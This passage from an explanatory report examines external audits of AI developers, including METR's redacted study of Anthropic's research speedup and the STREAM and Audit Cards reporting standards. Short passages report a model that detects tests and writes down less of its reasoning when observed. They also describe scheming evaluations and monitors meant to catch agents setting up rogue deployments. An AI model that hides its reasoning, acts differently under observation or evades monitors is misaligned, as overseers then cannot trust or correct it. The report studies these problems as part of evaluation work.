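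### METR's study of research at Anthropic

METR's November 5 report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the biggest test so far of what a reviewer can see and publish. The speedup matters because it could lead to dangerous AI abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave them data on how it trains its models, how much computing power each kind of training uses, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. They also interviewed Anthropic employees. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the arrangement began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

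METR's main estimate is that Anthropic now makes progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the earlier pace, a year of current progress would have taken about 16 months at the low end of that range and three years at the high end.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these models finished training between July and October.

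METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

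METR also listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and more automation could speed up the work further. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

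KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating at the time. METR published this finding even though it was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive was calling for slower progress.

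### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the results depended on the redacted material. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the study, METR says it supplied a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

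thezvi pointed out that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material left out. Readers learn that METR saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next year, but not how close any of the possible limits is. METR changed its mind about this more than once, so other specialists would want to check its judgment.

METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal for questions this important.

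McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he said the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

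The second reason is serious. If a particular training method doubled Anthropic's pace, a careful description of it could speed up every competitor within months. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much the company would have redacted for safety alone. It also seems unlikely that everything on the list described a method. A chart of how quickly scores rise shows competitors that faster progress is possible, which the headline had already revealed, but shows little about how to achieve it. Later in November, OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. So at least one competitor thinks it can release some internal measures of progress.

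Mowshowitz wrote that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before the study, which makes its finding more persuasive than if it had confirmed what the team predicted. But METR reports considerable disagreement within the team, and the estimate of about two is what most of the staff on the project believe. METR could publish each person's estimate without names, to show how much people who had seen the same evidence still differed, without revealing anything about Anthropic's methods.

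It would help more if Anthropic showed the unredacted study to a second qualified group, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and let that group state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's range. The public would still have to trust someone, but it would no longer depend solely on METR's reading of evidence that METR's own staff found ambiguous.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's new terms would have produced a fuller report. METR's embedded staff face only "narrowly defined" redactions, which should cover much less than "any non-public information". But the published categories are examples, and Anthropic might argue that details of its research methods belong with model architecture. The embedded team's first report should show how narrow the definition is.

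These are the main arrangements of 2026 for which enough of the terms are public:

| Arrangement | Access | Can the developer veto publication? | What can it redact? | Can the reviewer describe redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Internal models and answers to questions | No | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, but METR noted only those highly relevant to its conclusions |
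| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its unedited reasoning and some written answers | Yes | Whatever it declines to approve | Only with approval |
| Anthropic, lowest tier | Enough for a narrow investigation | Yes | Whatever it declines to approve | Only with approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No | Specified information | Yes, and can challenge them |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | No | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and can challenge them |
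| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and interviews | Not over conclusions about risk | Any non-public information | Yes, though some were hard to describe |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, records and staff | No general veto, but limits on using staff conversations | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

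## Are there standards to audit against?

Even an evaluator with an employee's access needs a standard to compare a company's records with. A financial auditor can conclude that a company recorded a sale too early, because accounting rules define when a sale counts. No comparable rule determines whether an AI developer was right to call a risk "very low". An auditor can still check the many ordinary facts in a risk report, but the lack of such a rule limits what they can honestly certify.

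### Cotra's argument that audits are premature

In September 2026, AI companies were promising to let outsiders verify their safety work. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worried that all this talk of verifying and auditing had come too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gave several reasons. All of them concern loss of control, the danger that AI systems will act against people's wishes and nobody will be able to stop them:

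- Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or just better at the tests.
- A finding may not hold for long. If AI suddenly begins to improve itself much faster, a company could have a far more dangerous model within months, and nobody can say with much confidence how likely that is.
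- Companies don't make claims that an auditor could cleanly prove or disprove. Their public statements are too general, and no company's statements cover all the important questions about loss of control.

Other evidence supports her point about measurement. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 UK AI Security Institute report on tests for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. Newer models are also harder to test. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Even if an auditor certified that OpenAI ran such tests correctly,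 readers wouldn't know how the model behaves when it detects no sign of being observed.

Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and devising tests for them. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work. Now they mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents, which leave out too much practical detail. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from faster progress, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also check whether an evaluator's evidence supports its conclusions, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks the industry needs this shared knowledge before it can agree on standards.

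Standards could plausibly form this way, but that depends on companies letting evaluators publish. Six weeks later, METR had to release its study of the pace of research at Anthropic without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Cotra thinks METR got closer to the ideal in its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it described its methods there without publishing the prompts or the code.

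Standards bodies have been cautious too. NIST has outlined a standard for AI testing but didn't expect to prescribe particular methods, because they were changing so fast. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, has written best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. AISI, the UK institute, expects agreement on such practices to make evaluations easier to compare. But the guidance is written for evaluators, so an auditor can't fail a developer for ignoring it.

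### Facts and promises that an auditor can check now

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could begin without settled science, because auditors can already check many factual claims and whether a company follows its own policies.

An auditor can find some serious failures by checking ordinary facts, without first solving the science of loss of control. To find the eleven-month failure of Anthropic's biological weapons filters, an auditor would have needed a list of every platform where people used the models and a test of the filter on each.

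A company's own policy is a less reliable standard. An auditor can check whether Anthropic publishes its risk reports on schedule. But when Anthropic decided that its models had not doubled the pace of progress, a finding METR questioned, an auditor could have certified only that the right people followed the required procedure, not that their decision was correct. Auditing companies against their own policies also gives them a reason to write vague ones, since a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break.

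Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing down the claims they want a developer to make. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, contains a design based on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply it to the AI systems that watch over a company's internal agents. Three of their six claims differ a lot in how far an auditor could certify them:

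- *Coverage.* Monitors run everywhere the company uses agents internally. An auditor can list those places and check each one.
- *Capability.* The monitors would detect agents that set up a rogue deployment. An auditor could stage 100 simulated attempts and certify that the monitors caught, say, 95. Specialists would have to judge whether a real attempt would look like the simulations.
- *Trust.* The company can trust the monitors, which are often built from its own models. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, nobody has a settled way to test this.

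Precise claims therefore deal with Cotra's complaint about vagueness, but they can't supply a missing method of measurement.

### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

The most detailed public criteria so far cover a small part of a system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what a developer should report about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They chose this subject partly because experts seem to agree more about which abilities would be dangerous there than in many other fields. The team came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research group GovAI, among others, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

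STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | What score would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability |
| Construction and grading of the test | 9 | How many questions there are |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model it tested, and with which safeguards switched on |
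| The model's performance | 3 | How many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the result is |
| Comparison with people | 5 | How human experts did, or why it has no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed its conclusion |

A report gets one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in someone else's paper about the test. The developer can leave out dangerous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publicly vouches for them. This exception gives outside reviewers a well-defined job when publishing the evidence, which is Cotra's ideal, would be unsafe.

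In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe the method in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Two of them scored most of the tests separately, but only one did the initial scoring of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object.

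Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. No report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, the laboratory test that later became important in the gpt-oss review. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met five of 19.

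All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last of these, and METR twice asked OpenAI about it. With a written criterion, a critic can mark the item as missing, and the company can't dismiss this as one reader's opinion.

The missing details can change what a reader believes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting in which the model had to pick one correct answer. This suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier format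 might hide an improvement.

Reed and his colleagues added the human scores missing from Google's report and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the test.

The study has some limits. All three authors had helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the low scores don't mean anyone ignored it. The authors also chose unusually detailed reports, and other developers would probably have scored lower.

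More importantly, STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full marks by clearly describing a terrible test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Most readers can score a report without access to the company. An auditor would be more useful for checking whether the report is true, for example by comparing the stated number of test runs with the company's logs.

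### Audit Cards, a standard for reporting on the evaluator

An evaluator's report can also mislead by leaving out who did the work and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist to prevent this, based on a review of 25 papers and interviews with ten experts. Evaluators would justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and disclose six kinds of context.

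To see how much of this evaluators already disclosed, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025. Each item got 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account:

| What the evaluator should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Who did the evaluation, with their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated, and when the findings will expire | 1.25 |
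| How they did it | 1.15 |
| What access, time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Many of the 20 reports were developers' accounts of their own tests, to which questions about choosing and paying an auditor apply less. But all seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. None of the 20 stated what would make its findings out of date. The researchers also examined 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks. Only eight required or recommended disclosures about the integrity of the process, and only two about access and resources.

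Evaluators have since begun to disclose more, partly by filling in the checklist in AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio and others follow. Before OpenAI released Astra, SecureBio agreed to test it in five business days but got only four. NPR found this in SecureBio's disclosure, which also noted that evaluators often need at least 20 under AEF-1. The disclosure lets anyone see how short the testing period was, and SecureBio had to narrow its assessment as a result. A customer who read only the biology results might have assumed that the testers had enough time.

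*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses a question from AEF-1 to show that the wording of a checklist matters. Evaluators have to state whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered "No" for its study of Anthropic, although one member of the team had been discussing a job there. The answer was accurate, but someone who relied on it alone would have missed an important conflict. METR evidently disclosed the talks elsewhere, since Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures.

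The scientific journal *PNAS* covers interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers and negotiations. These changes would be easy, and they are a good argument for having critics of the field review its standards as well as its reports.

### Taking apart "very low"

A developer that calls a catastrophic risk "very low" makes several claims at once. Suppose the risk is that a new model will help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer gave the model 200 questions about laboratory problems and decided beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. The model answered 104 correctly, or 52%. (The threshold comes from an example by McCaslin and colleagues. The other details are invented.)

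| Statement | Could an auditor certify it? | Could a specialist assess it? | Could a public reader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Result:* the model scored 52% | Yes, from the test logs | Yes, with the logs | Only the arithmetic, unless the test is public |
| *Method:* the developer set the 60% threshold before the test | Yes, from dated records | Yes, with the records | Only if the developer published it in advance |
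| *Method:* the testers drew out the model's full ability | Partly: which version, tools and number of attempts they used | Yes, ideally by trying to get a higher score | Partly, by testing the released model |
| *Inference:* a model that scores 52% can't give expert laboratory help | No | Yes, though specialists may disagree | Partly, by looking for gaps in the argument |
| *Inference:* without such help, a novice would probably fail | No | Yes, with evidence from trials on people | Partly, if that evidence is public |
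| *Judgement:* the remaining risk is "very low" | No, unless someone defines the term and a way to measure it | They can offer their own estimate | No, but they can ask what the term means |
| *Judgement:* the benefits justify the risk | No | They can inform the decision | They can judge for themselves |

How much a test result can support depends on details such as the number of questions. With 200 questions, a score of 52% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 45% to 59%, which is just below the threshold. With 50 questions, the range would be 38% to 66%, and the same score could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Readers can calculate this range only if the developer reports the number of questions, as STREAM requires.

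Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the developer reported its results accurately, 90% confident that it used the methods it described, and 90% confident that the inference is sound. If these are independent, the reader should be about 73% confident that the whole argument holds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An auditor who removed all doubt about the results and methods would raise that to 90%.

If the reader is only 50% confident in the inference, the same audit raises confidence in the conclusion from about 40% to 50%. Loss of control is closer to this case. An auditor could certify that a model attempted no sabotage in 1,000 test runs, but a model that recognises tests might behave differently outside them. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for inferences about loss of control and much weaker for the records they depend on.

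An argument can also fail even though its conclusion is true. METR thought this was the case with Anthropic's February argument about automated research. An auditor who could review only the developer's argument would have had to withhold approval, but a specialist could have looked beyond it.

Nobody could settle whether a "very low" risk rating is right by waiting to see what happens. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years without one. At 0.1% a year, that chance would be 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which figure was right, although the first risk is ten times the second. A developer could at least say which figure it means by "very low", so that specialists would have a specific number to dispute.

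Specialists have no special authority over whether the benefits justify the risk, because that depends partly on how much danger people will accept for cheaper software or faster medical research. An auditor's opinion on the results and records would still be useful to the public, provided the auditor also listed the inferences and judgements that the opinion did not certify.
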